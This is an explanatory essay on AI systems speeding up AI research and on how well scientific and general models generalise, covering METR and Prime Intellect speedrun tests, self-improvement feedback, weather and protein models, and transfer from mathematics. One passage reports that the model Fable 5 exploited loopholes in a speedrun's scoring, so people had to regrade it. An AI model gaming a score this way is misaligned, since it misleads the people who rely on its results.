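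Some of the human contributions were deep. Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its connections), came out of the speedrun in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21%. Companies have since used it to train models thousands of times larger. The AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe are shallower. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another merged two operations on the graphics processor, for about 0.9%. But comparing the best human idea with typical AI ones isn't quite fair. One human record came from lowering a constant from 30 to 15, and METR found that no record since early 2025 has gained more than 8%.

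METR had six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record. Each could spend up to $10,000 on a run of up to five days. When METR retested the results, the gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 still showed a speedup of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 one of about 1.5%.

To compare these gains with human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. On that estimate, Opus 4.8 achieved about as much as one person would in 24 hours. It kept up with people on budgets up to $3,300, above which people achieved more for the same money. This matches the crossover in the apple-picking example, but the $3,300 figure is very uncertain. If people need $10,000 for each 1%, the crossover rises to $14,400,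 and if they need only $1,000, it falls to $120. The starting record also included some AI improvements, so other agents had probably already found some of the easier improvements.

The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to include, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading the training data, which GPT-5.5 found by checking how long each step took.

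Newer models come closer to the best human result. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimiser. The agents had no internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 closed 82% in just under nine days.

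None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents beat the human record at the time by building on methods people had published. When their instructions required new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

Fable 5 found one kind of improvement that testing changes one at a time would have missed. When single changes stopped helping, it tried pairs of changes that each made training worse alone, and some of the pairs made it better. A person could have done the same search, but it would have been very tedious, because a hundred possible changes form 4,950 pairs.

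In a similar contest to train an image classifier, Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds by working with smaller versions of the images. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had found no improvement, according to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. But Fable also exploited loopholes in the scoring, so people had to regrade its solution to find out how much of the gain was real.

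None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or its successors. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR's test also left out Fable 5 and Opus 5. Since newer models have generally done much better, the results probably understate what agents can do now.

### Autoresearch, AlphaEvolve and a new learning rule

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on improving how a small language model was trained, a project he called autoresearch. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 whose gains added up. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but he did not consider them ground-breaking. Most of them adjusted settings. One changed the random seed, the number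 that fixes the program's chance choices, so its gain looks like luck.

At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, an 11% speedup would take one person about a month. It would probably have taken less time, because many people had already searched the speedrun's code for improvements, while only Karpathy had done much work on his. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in March 2026 could add between about a week and about a month of professional work, which any AI company could get by hiring someone for that long.

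AlphaEvolve's results are worth more money because Google runs so many computers. Besides recovering 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, AlphaEvolve made an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster. Google said this shortened total training time by 1%, so that part must have taken only about 5% of the time.

Adding more computing can also substitute for using it more efficiently. Google could have gained the same capacity by adding about 0.7% more machines. Many improvements in AI training work the same way. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model, the old method with twice the computing would have produced a similar model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. An AI company could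 easily afford 700 times the computing for a model as small as GPT-2, but not for its largest models, so better methods matter in practice at that scale.

The best candidate for an improvement beyond people's reach came from a specialised search instead of a research agent. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a program to search for a new reinforcement learning rule. Many copies of a game-playing program learned under a trial rule, and the search then adjusted the rule so that later copies would score higher. The final rule is a neural network, so it can use relationships that nobody would think to write as a formula. It beat existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also did well on games not used in the search.

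This is stronger evidence than a 1% gain on the speedrun, because researchers had worked on such rules for decades. But people may yet design an equally good rule by hand. Humans also designed the search, including what information the rule receives and what it can change.

### How strong is the feedback?

AI companies use their models to improve the next models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities: how much research effort improves the efficiency of AI training, how much that efficiency improves AI's capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research effort. If the product is above 1, the acceleration can sustain itself.

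They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, the product passes 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual increase at about 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period when Anthropic's models gained 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

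With an increase of 9% per point, each improvement leads to further gains that get smaller. If a new method makes training 10% more efficient, the better AI that results eventually adds another 5.5%, then about 3%, then less than 2%. The total gain, including the original 10%, is about 24%. At 15% per point, each gain would be as large as the one before.

The 9% estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers probably overstated how much AI helped them, which would make it too high. But the estimate is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

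Fast progress doesn't mean that the feedback is strong. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a similar threshold and shows that more money and compute can speed up research while the feedback stays below it. Feedback can also pass the threshold well before anyone notices research accelerating.

AI could greatly speed up its own development without adding a new kind of capacity. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation counts more capable AI as more research effort, which enough people could also supply, so the speedup doesn't require ideas that human researchers couldn't have. But if agents soon run out of improvements they can find, as in the apple-picking model, the feedback from better AI to faster progress will weaken unless each new AI system can find much harder improvements than the last.

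### Do more AI researchers need more computers?

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model, but each copy needs computers to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the models it released, and the rest for experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They found that researchers could replace computing power fairly easily when they assumed that the size of a useful experiment stays the same, but hardly at all when they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

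The answer greatly affects forecasts. Suppose salaries are a third of research costs, computing is the other two thirds, and the amount of computing is fixed. If Jones's bottleneck parameter θ is zero, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand makes research ten times as fast. If θ is −1, even an unlimited number of researchers makes it only 1.5 times as fast.

One speedrun contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But the speedrun's model trains in less than two minutes, while testing whether a new training method works on the largest models can cost millions of dollars. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, another LessWrong post, reports that the gains from new algorithms grow as models use more compute, so a researcher who tests only small models could overlook some of the most valuable ideas.

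When computing is scarce, good judgement about which experiments to run is worth more than extra researchers. Prime Intellect compared models after the same number of experiments, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad trial, or mistook a crash caused by their own programming mistakes for evidence against the idea. The stronger models repeated borderline trials and retried failed ideas when other parts of the program had changed. Good human researchers do this too, so AI's judgement would be a new kind of capacity only if it went well beyond theirs.

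### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026. A typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code and not in their value.

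The company also gives each new model a small training program to speed up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, but we don't know how much faster the researcher could make it in a month.

In another experiment, two researchers and a group of Claude agents separately studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed 23% of the gap between the expected worst and best results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as long in total, so a fairer comparison would be 20 people working for a week. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

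Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, this copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes without being a better researcher overall.

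In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible. If people led as much work as before and Claude's share was additional, total work grew by only about 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). A shortage of compute could also explain why the pace hasn't doubled even though researchers say they are four times as productive. If salaries are a third of research costs and compute stays fixed, fourfold productivity makes research about 1.6 times as fast when θ is zero, and 1.3 times when it is −1. Anthropic has found that code review is another bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

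Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken one person four years. Four engineers could have done it in a year, but the company had kept putting it off.

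## Do specialised scientific models work outside their task?

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. Astronomers could use his ellipses to predict where Mars would be next year, but not to calculate the height of a tide or the path of a cannonball. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation applies to all three. Under this law, the force between two bodies is

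F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, whether the bodies are planets or cannonballs.

A program that predicts well may have learned a rule that also holds outside data like its training data, or only a pattern that fits such data, as Kepler's ellipses fit the orbits of planets. Its score on familiar data can be the same either way. The difference matters for transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. If AlphaFold had learned the physics of proteins, we could expect it to help with many tasks besides predicting structures. Researchers have tested several specialised programs on cases that a pattern limited to familiar data would get wrong.

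### Planets

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. It was almost perfect on solar systems it had not trained on, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the truth, and 1 is a perfect match.)

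Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network's predictions were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had another program search for a formula that matched its predictions. If the network had learned gravitation, the search should have found Newton's law. Instead it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends only on one mass. When they repeated the search with a program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

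The test was harsh in one respect, because nobody could work out the size of the force on a light planet from its path alone. The force depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects the path. That may explain some of the errors, but the paths did contain the distances, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

The same paper suggests a reason for the failure. Networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello often misplaced pieces when used to reconstruct the board, but the incorrect board allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their training required.

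In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the planetary failure to how Vafa and colleagues had prepared the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues instead represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added small errors to the training data so the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

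With 100 past positions as input, the network's internal values matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they matched the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity. So a transformer can learn something like Newton's law from orbits. But the 100-position version made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse evens out small errors. A developer choosing the most accurate version would therefore have chosen the one that used Kepler's ellipses over the one that used Newton's force.

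Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for. They tried two positions because Newton's law has that form, and they found the force inside the network by searching for it. In a field where nobody knows the law yet, researchers wouldn't know which form to try or which quantity to search for. Liu and colleagues also only speculate that the Newtonian version would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

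### Storms

Traditional weather models use the equations of physics, which are the same for weak and strong storms, to calculate how air moves. AI weather models learn from records of past weather instead, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether one AI model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

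The researchers trained the model on weather data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which was a quarter of the data. For a second, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong cyclones. A third version lacked strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific, and a fourth only in the North Atlantic. They trained each of these versions, and one on the full data, five times from different random starting points, for a total of 25 models. They then tested the models by having them forecast 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

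Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, and for this test Category 5 meant below 970 hectopascals. The full version and the one with random gaps went below that level in nearly all forecasts of Hurricane Lee. The version trained without strong cyclones never went below 980, close to the 988 at which Sun and colleagues had cut off its training data. When they started its forecasts from a storm already stronger than that, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Yet it forecast ordinary weather, and even the paths of the strong cyclones, about as well as the others did, so forecasters could not have seen the problem in its average scores.

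The versions that lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better in that ocean. They forecast that every Category 5 test storm would intensify, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. In the Western Pacific, the version without local examples did about as well as the full version on 3 of 13 storms. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model that worked in five other ocean basins after training only on Western Pacific cyclones. However, the new storms need to have the same physics as the storms in the training data. Strong storms outside the tropics have equally low pressure but get their energy differently, and leaving them in the training data did not help FourCastNet.

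Two of the same researchers also worked on *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of a real storm that broke a local record. In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, while the previous maximum in the training records was 33. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The team retrained GraphCast after capping the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30, while its general accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that GraphCast had predicted the heavy rain by learning from heavy storms in other places, not by extrapolating from lighter rain in Dubai.

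The capping experiment is weaker evidence than the one that removed cyclones, because its training data falsely showed that such storms never brought more than 30 millimetres. Even a model able to extrapolate might have learned that limit. But GraphCast trained without the cap also underestimated the five heaviest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023. It forecast 30 to 60 millimetres for storms that brought 90 to 100, although its training data included one of 126. Rarity isn't the only cause, because these models also tend to blur small, intense features.

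Sun and colleagues expected their cyclone result to apply to other AI models, but they tested only FourCastNet, an older model. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared newer models with the main European physics-based forecast on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the location better than the physics-based forecast for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN and an older DeepMind model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based forecast came within about 10% of them. DeepMind had trained both models first on records that understate cyclone winds and then on better records, but the predicted winds stayed close to those in the first set.

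More training data of the right kind seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model whose developers added a database of cyclones to the usual weather records. The model predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models, and its track forecasts are as good as those the best global models make a day later. Neither this result nor Chalumeau's shows that AI can now extrapolate, because nobody removed the strong storms from the training data.

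Physics-based models still seem to forecast unprecedented weather better than AI models do. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, published the same year, in which AI models underestimated both how often records are broken and by how much, compared with physics-based models. AI models can also struggle when a storm of ordinary strength behaves unusually. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicts cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but does worse when a typhoon turns suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

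### Altered proteins

AlphaFold 3 correctly predicts where a small molecule attaches to a protein about 93% of the time on a standard test, if the user specifies which pocket of the protein to look in. A widely used physics-based program is right about 60% of the time. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested what AlphaFold 3 and three rival programs predict when the reason for the attachment is removed.

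Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket hold it in place. The researchers made three altered versions of the protein, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. They also ran a physical simulation of each version to find out whether ATP should still bind.

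| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four AI programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All leave it in nearly the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | Two leave it entirely in the pocket, and the others stay biased towards it |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All leave it in the pocket |

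The glycine result is less damaging than it looks, because the simulation also left ATP bound much of the time. The other two are clear failures. In some predictions, atoms of the protein and the ATP overlapped, which is physically impossible. The four programs may have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data, but three of them made the same mistake with a protein that was not. Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets in 285 complexes. AlphaFold 3 left the molecule in the same place in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

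The likely cause is how these programs use related proteins. Changing 11 amino acids out of hundreds barely affects a search for related proteins, so the program gets nearly the same information and makes nearly the same prediction. The programs also have to place the molecule somewhere, since their output can't indicate that it doesn't bind.

The programs did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative groups with more and more positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and one other program eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket. In a test with a sugar, the program Chai-1 moved the whole molecule away after the first small change. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the altered sugar still had an 81% chance of being bound and left only after a second change, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it too early.

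Some proteins can switch between two quite different folds. They provide a natural version of the same test because one sequence has two correct answers. Masters and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed AlphaFold's success with the second fold to memorising known structures. If so, its record on known switching proteins is a poor guide to how many unknown ones it would identify.

Despite these failures, predicted structures can still be useful for finding drugs. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* cites studies in which chemists searched for new binding molecules using either AlphaFold 2 structures or measured ones. They found about as many with each, and of about the same quality. AlphaFold could not have done these searches itself. It supplied only the protein's shape, and other software scored how well each molecule fitted, using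 formulas inspired by physics.

### Do models of matter learn the same thing?

Programs that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them offer better evidence of transfer. Molecules, crystals and proteins all obey the same physics, so one program could in principle learn from all of them. Meta trained UMA on five collections of simulated data that include both materials and molecules, though users still choose a setting for one or the other. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases in which such programs helped with tasks outside their original training. In one, researchers used the programs' internal values to accurately predict the signals that atoms in a protein give in a magnetic field. In the other, predictions about electrons in unfamiliar systems were more physically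 consistent than those of programs built for that task.

Edamadaka and colleagues compared how 59 models represent molecules, to test whether separately trained models arrive at the same description of matter. Some of the models take in the positions of atoms, others a line of text that encodes a molecule's structure, and others the sequence of a protein. Each model turns a molecule into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. Two models have similar representations if molecules with similar lists in one also have similar lists in the other.

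The models' representations were often similar, even when one model took in text and another took in atomic positions. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of UMA, the best one. The models may all be approaching the true structure of matter. Shared training data could also explain the similarity, since models trained on the same data resembled one another more than models with the same design did.

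Unfamiliar inputs help to distinguish these explanations. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested materials models on large, complex molecules, the models performed badly, but their representations became more alike overall. Nearly all the representations had lost the same important information. If the models had learned a universal description of matter, it should have held for these molecules too. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models still depend on their training data and that broader data would help.

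An unusual representation can still be a useful warning sign. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its representation was unlike those of the other good models. On a broader set of molecules, it did much worse than a model with a typical representation. This is only one case, but a chemist could compare a model's representation with those of other good models before relying on it for something new.

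### From one success to the next

A superhuman result on one narrow task is a good sign for another task in the same science if the physics is the same and the training data included comparable cases. Cyclones in another ocean meet both conditions. Cyclones stronger than those in the training data meet only the first, and FourCastNet did poorly on them. Researchers may be able to add the missing cases to the data, as WeatherNext Cyclones' developers did. But somebody has to measure or simulate those cases first, so research still needs laboratories and conventional computing.

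This limit is especially serious for research, because researchers often want to know what happens when they change something. When a protein engineer alters a binding site, the resulting protein may never have existed, and AlphaFold has no evolutionary relatives to compare it with. In Masters and colleagues' tests, a slow physics-based simulation handled such changes better than the fast AI program that beats older methods on ordinary proteins. In cases like these, additional conventional computing would have helped more than the AI did.

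A specialised model's success in one science is weak direct evidence that AI will succeed in another. FourCastNet, which forecasts weather, can't take in a protein sequence. Developers can reuse a method, as they have with transformers for language and orbits, but they have to train a new network on new data. AlphaFold needed about 100,000 measured protein structures, and FourCastNet needed 37 years of global weather records. The prospects for a similar model in archaeology therefore depend partly on whether archaeologists have comparable data.

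## Does skill in mathematics and code carry over to other sciences?

After a general-purpose model has learned from text, developers improve it with practice. The Economist describes the main technique as reinforcement learning on tasks with objectively correct answers. Mathematics and code suit this best because a computer can check the work.

In biology, checking an answer often requires an experiment. A computer that takes one second to check an answer can check a million in under twelve days. If each answer instead takes a week in a laboratory that can run a thousand experiments at once, checking a million would take about 19 years. Written questions are also harder to produce in biology. *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI benchmark (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), gave biology less weight than physics and chemistry in its exam-style set because fewer biology questions have a number or formula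 as the answer.

If practice in mathematics also makes a model better at biology, developers can do most of the training where answers are easy to check and still get a model that is useful across the sciences. Otherwise, they have to collect problems and answers in each science separately, and AI's research capacity will stay concentrated in a few fields.

### Training on mathematics alone

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a small model from Alibaba. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. They trained another on the same problems with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for each correct final answer. The table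 gives the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
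| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies got much better at the science questions, though they had practised only mathematics. But the copy that learned by imitation became worse at programming and at following instructions, while the copy that learned by reinforcement improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in more than 20 models from other developers, and the training method seemed to affect how well skills carried over more than the model's size or design did.

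The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation because the model practises on its own solutions, so its habits change less. When they compared the trained copies with the original, reinforcement learning had mostly changed how likely the model was to use words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation had changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

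Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's answers let a model solve problems it could not solve before. Huan's results suggest that this training can also make a model worse at other subjects.

The model's GPQA score probably rose because practice in mathematics taught it to reason more carefully with what it knew. It must have picked up the chemistry from its original training text, not from mathematics problems. The gain on medical questions, which probably depend more on recall, was only 2.6 points. Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. Scores on the planning test rose about sixfold after either kind of training, possibly because before that training the model often failed to give its answer in the required form.

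Transfer of this kind would help most in fields whose facts are already published, but it could not supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Huan and colleagues also used a small model and tests with short answers, so their study doesn't show how much transfer a leading model gets on a research project.

Some evidence suggests that skill also transfers from biology to other fields. The Economist reports preliminary research led by Yong Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which a version of Qwen trained on questions about protein folding became better at spatial, scientific and general reasoning. The article gives no figures. If the result holds up for larger models, it would mean that training in fields other than mathematics and code can also improve a model's performance elsewhere.

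Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told The Economist that his company is betting on a single model for all tasks. He cites the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that AI systems for tasks from chess to speech recognition improved once researchers stopped telling them how to approach the problem. This is evidence for general learning methods, but not that skill in one field carries over to another. A program that teaches itself chess by a method that also works for speech recognition may still be unable to recognize speech.

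### What a common factor shows

Another sign of broad ability is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive, and they were nearly equal for benchmarks as different as graduate science questions, programming and competition mathematics.

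A second, much smaller component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. So a model's rank in one subject is a fairly good guide to its rank in another.

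Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Two skills can correlate strongly even if neither improves the other. If we test children aged six to sixteen in French and swimming, the scores will correlate because older children have had more lessons in both. The same can happen with AI models. Suppose developers raise two skills by 10 points a year each, training in one has no effect on the other, and models released in the same year vary independently in each skill with a standard deviation of 10 points. Across models from five successive years,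 the correlation would be about 0.67, almost exactly what Epoch AI found between categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI published the essay after Google released Gemini 3, and newer Claude models may not fit this pattern. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would be less necessary if practice in one field improved performance in all the others. But they might buy such tasks even if skills transferred well, because some practice in the field itself would still help.

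The difference matters for forecasting even if scores keep rising everywhere. In the deep world, a science with little data and no automatic checks would still benefit from progress elsewhere, whereas in the contingent world it would have to wait until somebody paid to train models for it. Huan's experiment is better evidence of transfer than any correlation, because the researchers knew what they had added to the training.

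### Exam questions and research projects

The FrontierScience benchmark has two sets of questions. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the exam-style set. The research-style set contains problems that doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors might meet in their own work, each of which should take a scientist at least three to five hours. A separate AI model marks each research answer out of 10 against a list of points written by the scientist who set the problem, and a score of at least 7 counts as a success. GPT-5.2 got 77% of the olympiad questions right but succeeded on only 25% of the research problems.

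Part of this gap comes from the marking. A model that earned 6 points on every research problem would score zero, and open-ended answers are marked less reliably. Wang and colleagues also did not test people, so we don't know how a chemist would do on another chemist's problem. The scores date from January 2026 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since then. But the gap is consistent with the fact that olympiad questions resemble the tasks models are trained on.

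In FrontierScience, models did best at chemistry in both sets and worst at physics on the research problems. We might expect physics to lead if skill in mathematics carried over most to the subjects that use it most, but the physics problems may have been harder. The order also depends on the test. *ScienceArena* (2026), which uses recent olympiad papers with their original figures, reports medal-level scores in several international competitions but names chemistry as a bottleneck. The graders, all olympiad medallists, noted that models often misread images or got a molecule's structure wrong. FrontierScience uses only text, which may explain why chemistry looked easier there.

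Newer tests in physics cover whole research projects. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An agent receives instructions like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to read the literature, plan, calculate and write a paper. To pass, it must produce numbers that agree with the reference values and a paper that meets the physicist's essential criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%.

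By contrast, OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The gap may reflect the type of task rather than the subject. FrontierMath consists of set problems with known answers, whereas FrontierPhysics requires a piece of research, and Astra also does badly at open research in mathematics. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Four AI judges credited Astra with solving 14.0% of them on average, with individual counts ranging from 9 to 15 problems. No other model exceeded about 7%.

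AI judges can accept a flawed proof, so 14% may be too high. Still, Astra's successes included a physics problem about Linus Pauling's formula for the disorder that remains in a system at absolute zero. The question was whether the formula's error disappears as each point in a network gets more neighbours, whatever the size of the network. Other models proved special cases or reduced the problem to a step they could not prove. Astra gave a general bound, and all four judges accepted it. We would most expect skill in mathematics to carry over to this kind of physics, because the answer is a proof.

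FrontierPhysics shows more clearly what a model lacks when proof is not enough. The physicists examined Astra's attempts at a slightly lower effort setting and assigned one or more causes to each of 143 recorded failures. Insufficiently rigorous reasoning contributed to 48%, poor physical intuition to 34% and weak use of the literature to 27%. Plain mistakes in physics were much less common. Some agents checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the error. Others could not tell which source of error in an experiment was important.

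The low pass rates don't mean that people would do better in the same time. The original projects took an average of about 270 days and 140 hours of work each, or more than 8,000 hours in total. Opus 5.5 had at most ten hours per attempt, so it used at most about 37 agent-hours per pass, including failed attempts. But the physicists had already found a question worth asking and knew it had an answer, and a laboratory would still have to pick out the good papers.

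Grading is another source of error. You et al. found that graders had wrongly failed nine of Astra's 168 attempts, and correcting this raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. They also cite a September 2026 study by Ansari et al., in which experts re-marked leading physics benchmarks and concluded that models were close to the maximum score. Many apparent failures were mistakes in the marking or the questions. Models can therefore keep scoring low on a science benchmark for a while after they have learned the science.

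Neither FrontierPhysics nor OpenProblemBench tests chemistry or biology, where projects often depend on laboratory work. Strong results in theoretical physics would be weak evidence of AI's skill in those subjects.

### Can one number describe an AI system's ability?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against ranking intelligences on a single scale and warn against drawing broad conclusions from one kind of task. Their view is consistent with the same model being excellent at set problems and mediocre at whole projects. In people, a high IQ score may go with other abilities, but a machine that does well on the test may have none of them. Failure at one task doesn't justify broad conclusions either. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle has a blind spot, much as people have optical illusions, and may still be very good at recognising other things.

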